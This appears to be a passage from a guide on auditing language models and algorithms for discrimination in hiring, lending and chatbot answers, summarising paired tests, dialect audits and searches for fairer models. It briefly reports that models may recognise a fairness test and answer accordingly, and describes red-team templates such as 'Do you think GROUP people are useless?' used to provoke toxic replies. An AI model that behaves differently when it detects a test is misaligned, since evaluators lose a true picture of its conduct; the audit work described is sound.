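For an inconclusive result, the report should give the measured gap, the interval and the number of people needed to settle the question. For the second case in the table, it might read: "The program selected men more often than women. The measured gap was 6 points, and the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 10, so we cannot say whether it exceeds the limit of 5. The program has not passed." If the true gap is 6 points, showing that it exceeds 5 would take about 31,000 people per group. Reducing the gap may then be cheaper for the developer than continuing to measure it.

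## Paired tests of language models in hiring and lending

Most paired tests of language models follow a field experiment that the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, some under names common among white Americans, such as Emily, and some under names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports that the CVs with white names received 50 per cent more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Keita and colleagues cite a later experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

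Paired tests can be more exact with a model than with an employer. An employer who received the same CV under two names might notice, but a model that handles each request separately has no record of the first version when it processes the second. The tester can also submit thousands of pairs, repeat any of them, and see a score instead of only whether an employer called back. The test doesn't take up recruiters' time with fictitious applicants. The new difficulty is that a model may detect that it is a fairness test and answer accordingly.

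### Running the test

1. Choose the decision. The tester should use the question that the product will ask, such as whether to interview someone or what salary to offer. The main error is to test one decision and assume that the result holds for others. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, covered 70 decisions, from mortgages to parole, and worded each so that "yes" was the better answer for the person concerned.
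2. Write or collect the cases. Invented cases can easily include some that no applicant would submit. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a mortgage test with 1,500 pairs, drew incomes of $40,000 to $150,000 and loans of $200,000 to $1 million at random, so a person earning $40,000 could end up asking for $1 million. Real applications avoid this, and human reviewers can catch much of it. Tamkin and colleagues discarded templates that could produce phrases such as "a 90-year-old child", then asked raters to check a sample of the rest. The cases should also include close calls, because a model that rejects everyone can't show a gap.
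3. Choose the signal. Testers usually use names, and often go wrong by treating them as a signal of race alone. Names also suggest class, education and citizenship. Using many names per group stops one odd name from deciding the result, but any class difference between the two lists remains. The tester should also ask the model which race and sex it infers. When Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, did this, the answers matched the intended group more than 90 per cent of the time in most cases.
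4. Vary the prompt. A single short prompt is a poor guide to a product that adds job descriptions and company policies. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt by having GPT-4 translate it into a foreign language and back. They also replaced the name of a racially diverse Texas school district with that of a mostly white one in West Virginia, and found similar gaps.
5. Repeat. Answers can drift between runs, and a tester who runs all the men's CVs before the women's could mistake drift for a gap. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, submitted every CV three times in random order. Scores shifted significantly between runs in 13 of 39 combinations of model and job, by as much as 9 points out of 100.
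6. Score the answers. If the model ranks several candidates, the tester has to rotate their order. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that the first candidate on the list gained 0.11 places on average. That was about twice the largest demographic difference in the same rankings, though the margin of error was too wide to be sure which was larger.
7. Analyse the pairs, using the paired statistics from the previous section. The groups must have the same cases. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's test, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white ones on a five-point scale. But the Black names in that part happened to be on weaker applications, and the gap shrank to 0.01 points when the researchers compared like with like.

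### Hiring experiments

In Keita and colleagues' study, models gave higher salary estimates to male CVs than to female ones, but the CVs also differed in wording, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To separate the effect of gender from that of wording, the researchers ran a second experiment on 300 CVs, changing only the name, title and pronouns. Three of four models still gave the male version a higher estimate when acting as a regular recruiter, but only one did when acting as a senior HR expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the original gap. The adjectives and other descriptions accounted for the rest, so a test that changes several signals at once can greatly overstate the effect of a name.

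Vohra and Ravikiran tested five much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 invented profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and gave every profile 40 different names. The models rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four people side by side. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56 per cent of applicants, and the racial gap was 0.2 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval excluded a gap of more than about half a percentage point in either direction.

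Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to check that their method could have found a real one. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish a planted gap of 0.10 from zero. Any tester can copy this check, and without it a finding of "no gap" is weak evidence that no gap exists.

The researchers also checked whether the models could identify the test. When four copies of one CV appeared together under names from different racial groups, the models ranked them equal every time. They also ranked copies equal when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties may mean only that the CVs were the same. When the models were asked afterwards what the request was for, 89 per cent of their answers described a fairness or bias test. The researchers therefore relied on rankings in which qualifications varied too, with the names balanced across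 strong and weak candidates. In those rankings, only 2 per cent of the models' open-ended answers mentioned a fairness test.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 14 models decided whether to advance candidates to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced candidates with white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names. It advanced only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. None of the newer models significantly favoured white names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender bias favoured women, by between 0.2 and 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on either measure. The paper suggests that developers' later training first reversed the bias and then reduced it, but a single 2023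 model is weak evidence for a trend.

Both of these 2026 studies used short prompts, so they may have missed the kind of gap that Karvonen and Marks found by adding realistic hiring context. Adding a company's name, its location and text from its careers page raised Mistral Small's racial gap from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points, which disappeared when the models had to reason before answering but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

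Every gap favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The careers page came from Meta and praised diversity, but deleting that language made little difference. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex on 63 CVs, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. Karvonen and Marks did not test the models that Vohra and Ravikiran used, so the two studies do not establish whether realistic prompts would bring out gaps in the newer models.

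Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. Webster reports that the models favoured white-associated names in 85 per cent of tests, and Keita and colleagues report that the models favoured female-associated names in only 11 per cent. Wilson and Caliskan found Black men at a disadvantage in up to 100 per cent of cases. These percentages measure how often the models favoured one group, not by how much, so a tester can't compare them with a gap in selection rates.

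Gaebler and colleagues used unusually realistic material, drawn from 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in Texas that they obtained through a public records request. They took the 801 applications that included both a CV and a video interview and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They then asked eight models to rate the applicants from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above white ones, by moderate amounts. GPT-3.5 was about average in this respect, although it favoured white names and men in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. The direction of bias therefore did not simply reverse from one generation of models to the next.

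Tamkin and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested the company's own model, Claude 2.0. They varied the person's age, race and sex in each of their 70 decisions, which produced 9,450 questions, and recorded the probability of "yes". They converted each probability to log odds, a scale without upper or lower limits, and compared it with the figure for a 60-year-old white man. A difference of +1 would raise a 50 per cent chance of approval to 73 per cent. Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured older people. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal removed much of the difference. Karvonen and Marks later used the same scenarios as one of their simple starting points.

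### Lending experiments

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, the largest recent lending test, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) varied applicants' neighbourhoods rather than their names. They took real mortgage applications from areas that were mostly Black or Hispanic, or that had many Asian residents. They then made a second version of each, moving the applicant to a mostly white area of similar relative income in the same city region. Income, loan amount, debts and loan-to-value ratio stayed the same. Four small open models assessed the resulting 8,373 pairs under four prompts.

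| Model | Average gap in denial rates | Gap when told to ignore the neighbourhood | Gap when cast as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 points | 5.6 points | 14.1 points |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 points | 8.2 points | 9.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1 points | 4.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 points | near zero | 1.8 points |

A positive gap means the model denied the version from the minority area more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 denied 54.7 per cent of the original applications and 34.0 per cent of the versions from white areas.

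The models also had to choose reasons for each denial from the standard list that American lenders use, which revealed problems that a test of approvals alone would have missed. Mistral denied the two versions about equally often, but when it denied both, it gave more reasons for the one from the minority area. For Hispanic areas in New York, it cited "Other" in 51 per cent of these denials, against 8 per cent for the matching white areas. An applicant can't fix or dispute "Other", and American credit rules require lenders to give specific reasons. Llama Open Finance cited credit history more often for minority areas, even though the prompt contained no credit history.

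The gaps would probably differ in size at a real lender. The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents outright, which a lender could leave out. It also lacked credit scores and savings, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. Real lenders had denied every application in the file. The models are also much smaller than those a bank would probably choose.

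Two earlier mortgage studies, which Agarwal and colleagues summarise, stated the applicant's race directly. Bowen and colleagues created 6,000 applications from 1,000 real records, varied race and credit score, and found racial disparities in GPT-4 Turbo's decisions. Cook and Kazinnik used simulated applicants who were identical except for race, and found larger gaps than in historical lending. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models, changing only the applicant's name, and found no significant gap in lending. But they used only 12 credit files, and a small penalty might not have shown up in their lending rankings.

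### Why the results conflict

Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest preference for Black names of any model in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, but also the widest gap against minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage test. The same model can apparently favour a group in one task and disfavour it in another. Hiring tests show a similar split by sex. Most newer models chose women more often for interviews, but all five models in Keita and colleagues' study estimated higher salaries for men.

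Results also depend on how a test signals race or gender. Claude 2.0's preference for people who were not white was much smaller when Tamkin and colleagues used names instead of stating race, and for Black names it was no longer statistically significant. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) traces most of the bias it found to explicit demographic labels. Employers rarely give a screening model such labels, so a test that uses them may find bias that would seldom affect a real applicant. But names can be too weak a signal, even with other cues. When Keita and colleagues gave each CV a name and a line about memberships, four models identified the Native American versions as Native American in only 48 per cent of answers.

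In the same test of open models, assertive wording in job advertisements lowered female candidates' scores, and more cooperative wording partly reversed this. An employer could therefore change the gender gap in scores by rewriting the advertisement, without changing the model or the CVs.

The form of the answer can also affect the result. A study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. However, they let the models declare ties, and they accept that forcing the models to choose might have produced part of the original effect. The choice of cut-off can also change which group appears favoured. Among Gaebler and colleagues' original teaching applications, GPT-3.5 gave the top score of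 5 to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to white ones, but gave white applicants a score of at least 4 more often. The sample was too small to be confident of either difference.

A tester therefore can't predict the size or even the direction of a product's gap from published results for the same model. The test has to use the product's own question, prompt and form of answer, with the kinds of signal that appear in real applications.

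### A screener that cannot judge

A program that gives every CV 90 out of 100 would pass any paired test, because changing the name never changes the score, but it would be useless for choosing between candidates. In 2025, Webster looked for this problem in the free versions of eight chatbots, using 13 models in all.

The first part of the study was an ordinary bias test. Webster wrote three CVs: a strong one for a finance director, a reasonable one for an HR manager, and a weak one for a senior job in fraud prevention. Each appeared under 18 names and without a name. On the finance and HR CVs, the fast version of Grok gave all six combinations of race and sex the same average score as the CV without a name, which made it the fairest model in the study by that measure.

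Webster then submitted the nameless CVs for the wrong jobs. These are the scores for the HR job:

| CV | ChatGPT, fast version | Grok, fast version |
|---|---|---|
| HR manager | 83 | 92 |
| Call-centre manager (the fraud CV) | 61 | 92 |
| Finance manager | 24 | 89 |

Another test used two CVs from career service-industry workers who had applied for the finance job. One was well written, and the other used financial terms absurdly, such as in a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. Grok gave the first CV 15 and the second 92, while ChatGPT gave both low scores. Grok was apparently responding to vocabulary rather than experience. Such a screener could still disadvantage a group whose members are less likely to know the expected jargon, and changing the names on the CVs would not reveal this.

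Webster's bias figures are less reliable than these competence results, because each combination of race and sex had only nine ratings per CV. The competence test needs few cases because it looks for very large failures. A tester can add it to any paired test by including pairs with the same name where one CV lacks a qualification that the job requires. If that CV doesn't score lower, similar scores across names are not evidence of fair judgement.

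### What a paired test cannot see

A paired test misses a neutral criterion that harms one group. The retailer's program, for example, deducts the same points for a career break whether the name on the CV is Emma or James. Removing names from applications doesn't solve this problem. Gaebler and colleagues deleted names, pronouns, titles and colleges from the teaching applications and reran GPT-3.5, and the impact ratios hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex fairly accurately from the remaining text, perhaps because of the jobs they had held or the way they spoke. A language model might therefore treat people differently because of traits it has inferred, even if changing the name has no effect.

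Testers can replace more of these clues, but they soon have to decide what counts as a qualification. Karvonen and Marks signalled race by adding membership of an alumni network to the CVs, from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one of similar standing, and the models again favoured the Black candidates. But colleges differ in prestige and in what they teach, so an employer could argue that the two CVs were no longer equal.

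Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tried to measure how much disparity remains after this kind of correction. The test used an income above $50,000 in US census data as a stand-in for a successful job application. Barach reset each person's sex, race and age group to those of the favoured group, scored the person again, and corrected the decisions that changed. The impact ratio rose substantially but did not reach four-fifths, because the protected characteristics still correlated with education, working hours and type of employer. A paired test would treat these three factors as legitimate and hold them equal.

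Running a paired test and a population test on the same applications can show where a gap comes from. If the program selects fewer women and also scores the same CV lower when it has a woman's name, the developer has to stop it from responding to the name. If only the selection rates differ, the tester should look for a criterion such as a penalty for career breaks.

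## Testing systems that write or converse instead of deciding

Suppose the retailer stops scoring CVs and has a language model summarise them instead. A recruiter reads each summary and decides whom to interview. Because the recruiter makes the selection, a tester can't calculate selection rates from the model's output. The tester could compare the summaries themselves, for instance by length or accuracy, but would then have to show that the differences affect who gets an interview. Similarly, a shop's chatbot can leave a customer worse off by answering wrongly, even though it hasn't refused the customer anything.

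*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments showing how common discrimination tests of generative AI can mislead. The experiments used models mostly from 2023 and 2024, which are far weaker than current ones, so the figures don't describe today's products. A tester could still make the same mistakes with a newer model.

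### Equal summaries, unequal interviews

For the first experiment, GPT-4o wrote 250 CVs for social workers in the New York area, based on randomly chosen traits such as age, education and hobbies, but not race. Zollo and colleagues made four copies of each, with names typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Five small models then summarised all 1,000 CVs.

The researchers first scored the summaries with ROUGE, as a developer might. ROUGE measures how closely a text's wording matches that of a reference text, here a summary by a larger model. Each model's average score differed by no more than 0.02 between groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-2-7B scored highest, so a developer might have released it and claimed that no less discriminatory alternative existed.

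Another model, Llama-3-70B, then simulated the hiring decision. It rated each candidate from 1 to 10 based only on the summary and selected those who scored at least 9 for an interview. Using Llama-2-7B's summaries, it selected white candidates about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic ones. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap was under 2 points.

One pair of summaries shows what ROUGE can miss. Qwen2-7B described "John Harris" as "dedicated and compassionate" but "Diego Hernandez", with the same CV, only as "dedicated". Harris's summary was also over a third longer. Only Harris got the interview, although Hernandez's summary had the better ROUGE score. When the researchers compared summaries by tone, length and words that suggest emotional intelligence or reliability, Gemma-2-2B was fairer than Llama-2-7B on every measure.

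The evidence for the 5-point gap is weak. With 250 CVs per group, the exact gap of 5.2 points amounts to 13 interviews. That would be significant under McNemar's test only if the manager had decided differently on fewer than 44 of the 250 pairs, and both the summaries and the ratings were partly random. When the researchers removed the names before Llama-2-7B wrote its summaries and restored them for the manager, the gap fell to 2 points, or 96 interviews against 91. They concluded that most of the discrimination came from the summaries, but the difference between a gap of 13 interviews and a gap of 5 could easily be due to chance.

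*Bias in the Tails* examined the same problem with nearly a million summaries, also by models from 2024, and found a different pattern. Each CV appeared under eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. The models had to avoid gendered pronouns and write three factual sentences, followed by a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. Nearly all the summaries also left out the applicant's name.

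The facts and average tone hardly changed with the name, but the fourth sentence occasionally changed a lot. Llama 3.1 described a candidate for a chief executive's job as having "the ability to direct staff" when given an Asian woman's name, and as having experience of "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" when the same candidate was given a Black man's name.

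Two models then played the manager. When they read the CVs directly, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence, it showed no detectable gap between groups, but individual applicants' results became less stable. The researchers measured this with a flip rate, the share of pairs of names for which the same CV would get opposite decisions. If three of the eight versions pass, for example, 15 of the 28 possible pairs disagree. These are the average flip rates with a pass mark of 6 out of 10, for summaries by Gemma:

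| What the simulated manager read | GPT-4o-mini as manager | Gemma as manager |
|---|---|---|
| The CV | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| The fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

A recruiter who reads only the verdict may therefore treat applicants less consistently than one who reads the whole summary. Comparing group averages would not reveal this, because no group consistently gains or loses.

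Much of the instability would occur even if the name stayed the same. In 72 to 88 per cent of the cases where a new name shifted the summary's fourth sentence unusually far, rerunning the model with the same name also shifted it unusually far. A company can use such reruns to find unstable summaries and send them to a person for review, without knowing any applicant's race.

### Measuring the gap at the decision

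The remedy is to follow the text to the decision it feeds and measure the gap there:

1. Trace the text to a decision. The tester finds out who reads the summary, what they decide and whether they also read the CV. Raman and colleagues argue that deployers should run rigorous fairness tests because they are closer to users.
2. Generate text for matched cases. The tester changes only the name and collects several summaries for each version, to separate the effect of the name from chance.
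3. Recruit or simulate the decision-makers. A human recruiter should see only one version of each CV. The recruiters should use the retailer's real form and, if the retailer limits the number of interviews, work under the same limit.
4. Measure the gap in their decisions against the tolerance set in advance. Differences in tone or length can help explain a gap, but they can't replace this measurement.
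5. Hide the name at one stage at a time to find where the gap arises.

The last step gives four versions of the test:

| Name in the CV that the model summarises | Name in the summary that the manager reads | Possible source of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The summary, the manager or both |
| Yes | No | The summary's wording |
| No | Yes | The manager's reaction to the name |
| No | No | Chance or a fault in the test |

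Zollo and colleagues ran the first and third versions. *Bias in the Tails* ran a test most like the second and found that the gap between groups largely disappeared. This suggests a company could reduce some discrimination by keeping names out of summaries, but both studies used a model as the manager, and their summaries followed different formats.

Using human decision-makers makes the test expensive. The tester needs about 1,400 decisions per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between interview rates of 38 and 33 per cent. If each recruiter reads 20 summaries, comparing two groups takes about 140 recruiters.

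### Can a language model stand in for a manager?

A simulated manager can read thousands of summaries cheaply, but it may not decide as a person would. Zollo and colleagues say they did not intend to simulate hiring with high fidelity, and *Bias in the Tails* involved no hiring professionals. The latter study's two simulated managers also differed from each other, with GPT-4o-mini's flip rate almost twice Gemma's when they read CVs directly.

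A bigger problem is that a model and a person may have opposite biases. Employers favoured white names in the field experiments described in the previous section, while several language models favoured Black names or showed no clear gap. If the summaries include names, a test with a simulated manager could pass a system that produces a gap when real recruiters use it. Recruiters may also check the CV, skim when they are tired, or distrust a summary that sounds too enthusiastic.

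Simulated managers are still useful for finding large differences and deciding which summarising models to test with people. The tester should then have real recruiters judge a random sample of the same summaries, and compare the gap between groups in the recruiters' decisions with the gap in the simulated ones. High overall agreement isn't enough, because simulated managers could agree with recruiters on 95 per cent of cases and differ mainly on applicants from one group.

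If the company plans to have a second model read the summaries, that model makes the actual decisions, so the tester should use it with the company's own prompt and cut-off.

### Provoking a chatbot

Developers often run adversarial tests, called red teaming, on open-ended chatbots. The EU AI Act requires these tests for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but Zollo and colleagues point out that official guidance doesn't specify how to run them. Their second experiment shows how much the choice of questions matters.

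Seven models each wrote 1,000 hostile questions with a blank for the name of a group, working from ten examples such as "Do you think GROUP people are useless?" The researchers filled the blank with "women" and put the questions to four chatbots. A classifier scored the toxicity of every sentence in each answer from 0 to 1. A question counted as a successful attack if any sentence in the answer scored 0.2 or higher.

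Llama-3-8B appeared the most prone to offensive answers about women overall across the seven sets of questions, but the least prone on the set that Mistral-7B wrote. A developer who used only that set to find the least offensive chatbot would have picked the wrong one, and a developer who wanted a flattering result for Llama-3-8B could have chosen that set deliberately.

Zollo and colleagues recommend combining several attack methods and publishing the code, the prompts and the names of the models that wrote the questions. A tester should also check whether the ranking changes with the toxicity threshold, which the researchers raised to 0.5 in their next experiment.

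This experiment measured offensiveness about one group, not a gap between groups, so a chatbot that insults everyone equally would score badly without discriminating. To find a gap, the tester can put "men" and "women", or several religions, into the same questions and compare the success rates. The prompt also told the chatbots they could be "negative", which makes the test even less like ordinary use. The template produced some odd questions, including one about whether "women people" have souls. Human testers, including the volunteers discussed in a later section, can write more natural ones.

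### Long conversations, agents and changed settings

Most tests stop after one question and answer. In the third experiment, Zollo and colleagues put zero, one, three or five harmless exchanges, drawn from school maths problems or medical questions, before each hostile question, this time about gay people. Gemma-2-2B gave more toxic answers than the larger Gemma-2-9B when the hostile question came first, but the larger model generally gave more toxic answers after the harmless exchanges. The size of the effect varied with the subject and with the model that wrote the hostile questions.

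These conversations were artificial because the researchers pasted in unrelated questions with ready-made answers. Testing a real conversation is harder. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, explains that a tester can't replay a whole chat under a different name, because a different first answer from the chatbot might have led the user to write something else next.

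A tester can supply the user's side of a conversation in three ways, each with a drawback. A fixed script keeps the user's messages identical but can stop making sense after an unexpected answer. A second model can play the user and respond naturally, but it may treat the chatbot differently depending on the character it is playing. Recruited people avoid both problems, but they cost more, and their messages vary more, so the tester needs a larger sample.

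Zollo and colleagues also call for tests of agents, systems that use tools and act over many steps, although their own experiments don't include any. Small gaps can add up across those steps. Suppose a recruiting agent searches for candidates, writes to some of them and books interviews with those who reply. If women's chance of getting through each of these three steps is 90 per cent of men's, every step passes the four-fifths rule. But women's overall chance of an interview is about 73 per cent of men's (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which fails it. The tester should measure the gap in interviews booked, and keep a log of every step to find out where the gap arose.

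The fourth experiment varied the guidance scale, a setting that users can change and that makes pictures less novel at higher values. The researchers used the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 to make 128 pictures each of a white, Black, Asian and Hispanic woman at different guidance scales, and a classifier scored how sexualised each picture was. At a guidance scale of 3 the groups had similar scores, but from about 7 upwards the pictures of Hispanic women scored far higher than the rest.

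A test at the lowest temperature would have missed this gap, although the experiment doesn't show that temperature affects text models the same way. If only some settings produce such a gap, the developer can block them.

### Worse answers for some users

A chatbot can also serve some users worse than others. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for this in 2024 because it can remember a user's name. Eloundou and colleagues took the opening messages of real chats and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. They covered six models, two genders, four racial groups and 66 common tasks. A language model compared the answers, so the team could analyse millions of chats without people reading them all.

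The researchers found no significant differences by gender or race in the quality of responses, such as their accuracy or clarity. A chatbot might by chance suggest nursing to Mary and medicine to John in one run and the reverse in the next, so to measure harmful stereotypes they subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. For example, if 30 pairs of responses in 10,000 fitted a stereotype and 22 reversed it, the net rate would be 0.08 per cent.

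The rate for gender was below 0.1 per cent on random English prompts. An average across all tasks would have hidden the higher rates on open-ended tasks, including more than 2 per cent when GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, wrote stories.

Tiny changes in wording also affected the results. One user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of teaching and engineering projects varied with the user's name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

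People's judgements of gender stereotypes closely matched the model's, but the match was weaker for race, so the racial results are less reliable. Like other paired tests that change only the name, the method misses differences in how groups write. Outsiders can't repeat the study on the same private chats, but OpenAI published how its models receive user information so that others could run similar tests.

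OpenAI still uses a version of this test, which it describes in the system card for GPT-5.6, the report that accompanied the model. In more than 600 difficult prompts, the user gives a typically male or female name and then asks for something, such as a fairy tale. GPT-4o grades the differences between the responses. This version doesn't compare racial groups.

OpenAI chose prompts that had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o-mini and divides the resulting score by ten to estimate bias in normal use. A newer model might be biased on different prompts, and ten might be the wrong divisor for it. An outside tester could check both by running the test on a new sample of ordinary requests.

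All users write to a chatbot in some dialect, though many never give their name. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes a test that requires only the ability to ask the chatbot questions. The tester chooses a chatbot, collects realistic questions, rewrites them in several dialects, submits them, and compares the quality of the answers. The definition of quality depends on the product. For example, a shopping assistant should answer directly, while a maths tutor may be right to withhold the answer.

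Rewriting the questions is the hardest part. Harvey and colleagues examined a set of tweets in African American English that paid workers had translated into standard American English. The workers had often removed swearing or made the tweets more formal, so a chatbot might respond differently to the two versions for reasons other than dialect. Rewriting with a language model can also distort the comparison, because models tend to exaggerate dialects. The researchers prefer questions from people who speak the dialect or, failing that, software that applies grammatical rules documented by linguists.

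Researchers used software to test Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 720 versions of questions that Amazon had published. The versions covered standard American English and five other dialects, with and without punctuation and typing errors. Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English.

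Leaving out the verb "to be", which is normal in African American and Singaporean English, caused many of the problems. When a question about a specific product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly 6 per cent of the time. When the question was "This jacket machine washable?", in 25 of 36 cases Rufus searched for other products instead of answering.

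Harvey and colleagues typed these questions into Amazon's app by hand. They also built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o-mini and a system prompt posted online as Amazon's. The copy matched the original more than 90 per cent of the time in whether it expressed uncertainty or asked for clarification. But the copy had no access to Amazon's product data, so they couldn't use it to check whether Rufus's answers were correct.

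The results show that Rufus handled certain kinds of text badly, but they don't show how often real speakers of these dialects get worse answers, since people may write to a chatbot differently from the software. Some of the software's Chicano English questions were identical to the originals, so the test may also have understated any problem with that dialect. If a developer trained Rufus to handle the missing verb, the tester would need new questions, preferably from speakers of the dialects.

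## Comparing candidate versions and testing again

A developer whose system fails a test can look for another version that does the same job with a smaller gap between groups. Under disparate-impact law, a firm may have to justify refusing to use such a version.

### Why equally accurate versions differ

Training a model involves random choices, such as which records it learns from and in what order. Two runs of the same procedure can therefore produce models that are equally accurate but make mistakes about different people.

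Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of two groups, and 400 in each group would repay. Model X refuses everyone who would default, but also 20 good borrowers in group A and 80 in group B. Model Y refuses the same defaulters and 50 good borrowers in each group. Both models are right about 900 of the 1,000 applicants. Model X approves 76 per cent of group A and 64 per cent of group B, while model Y approves 70 per cent of each.

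In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) measured how much models vary in this way by training about 4 million of them on public data about incomes, jobs and mortgages. The gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else was often about 20 percentage points wider in the least equal model than in the most equal one, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5 points. The main exception was one type of mortgage model, for which achieving the smallest gap lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

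A real lender would probably gain less, because models trained on more data tend to resemble one another more closely. Hays and colleagues trained each model on no more than 3,000 records, while lenders often have hundreds of thousands. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, a 2024 paper, calls for studies of searches for such algorithms in real hiring and lending.

### How a search works

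The developer decides how much accuracy it is willing to lose, trains many versions, and discards those that lose more than that. It then picks the remaining version with the smallest gap. The versions can differ in their random starting points, inputs, settings or type of model.

Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed about American lending described a narrower search called drop-one analysis, in which the developer removes one input at a time and retrains the model. This works poorly when inputs carry overlapping information. A few described training thousands of versions and choosing the fairest within a performance tolerance of 1 or 2 per cent. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes that developers also compare whole families of models for fairness, at the stage when they already compare them for accuracy.

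Critics object that a search could go on for ever, because the next version might always be better. Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule. The developer decides what it costs to train another version and what a one-point cut in the gap is worth, then stops when the expected gain no longer covers the cost. Nobody knows the expected gain exactly, but the developer can calculate an upper limit. After t versions from the same random procedure, the chance that the next one will beat the best so far is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most

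1 − [20(t − 1) + 1]^(−1/(t − 1)).

Since no version can reduce the gap below zero, multiplying this by the best gap so far gives a limit on how much the next version will reduce it on average. If the best gap is 6 points after 60 versions, that limit is 0.7 points. With the same gap after 1,000 versions, it is 0.06 points. In the experiments, the actual gain had fallen to hundredths of a point per version by about the 60th.

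Hays and colleagues estimate that training all 4 million models would cost about $165 on rented computers. Larger models and datasets would cost more. The stopping rule covers only one training procedure, so a lender that has gained all it can from retraining might still do better with different inputs.

Outsiders rarely have the data or computing power to search for a better model. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, suggest training as few as seven small models to estimate the best accuracy attainable at each size of gap, then projecting the results to a model as large as the disputed one. The outsider needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the disputed model's size and how much data it learned from. The method could show that a better model probably exists, but its developers have so far tried it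 only on artificial data. A court might also want to see an actual alternative the firm could have adopted.

Computing power is often a smaller obstacle for lenders than how they organise the work. Many keep data on race away from the people who build models, to avoid disparate treatment. One interviewee told Black and colleagues that modellers would learn only that they had to change a model, without seeing the analysis behind the decision. Executives can also reject a fairer version and accept the legal risk. In Elicitation's *(Un)supervised*, a newsletter article about the same interviews, one participant says many institutions want "a credible performance" of searching for fairer versions to satisfy regulators. Interviewees said that visits from examiners were the main reason for this work, so it may decline now that federal regulators are abandoning disparate impact in credit.

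### The Upstart monitorship

Few public documents describe a search on a real lending model. The main exception concerns Upstart, the online lender that once held a no-action letter. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a study concluding that lenders such as Upstart charged some borrowers more because they had attended colleges that mainly served Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the centre and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. The firm published four reports, the last of which was *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024).

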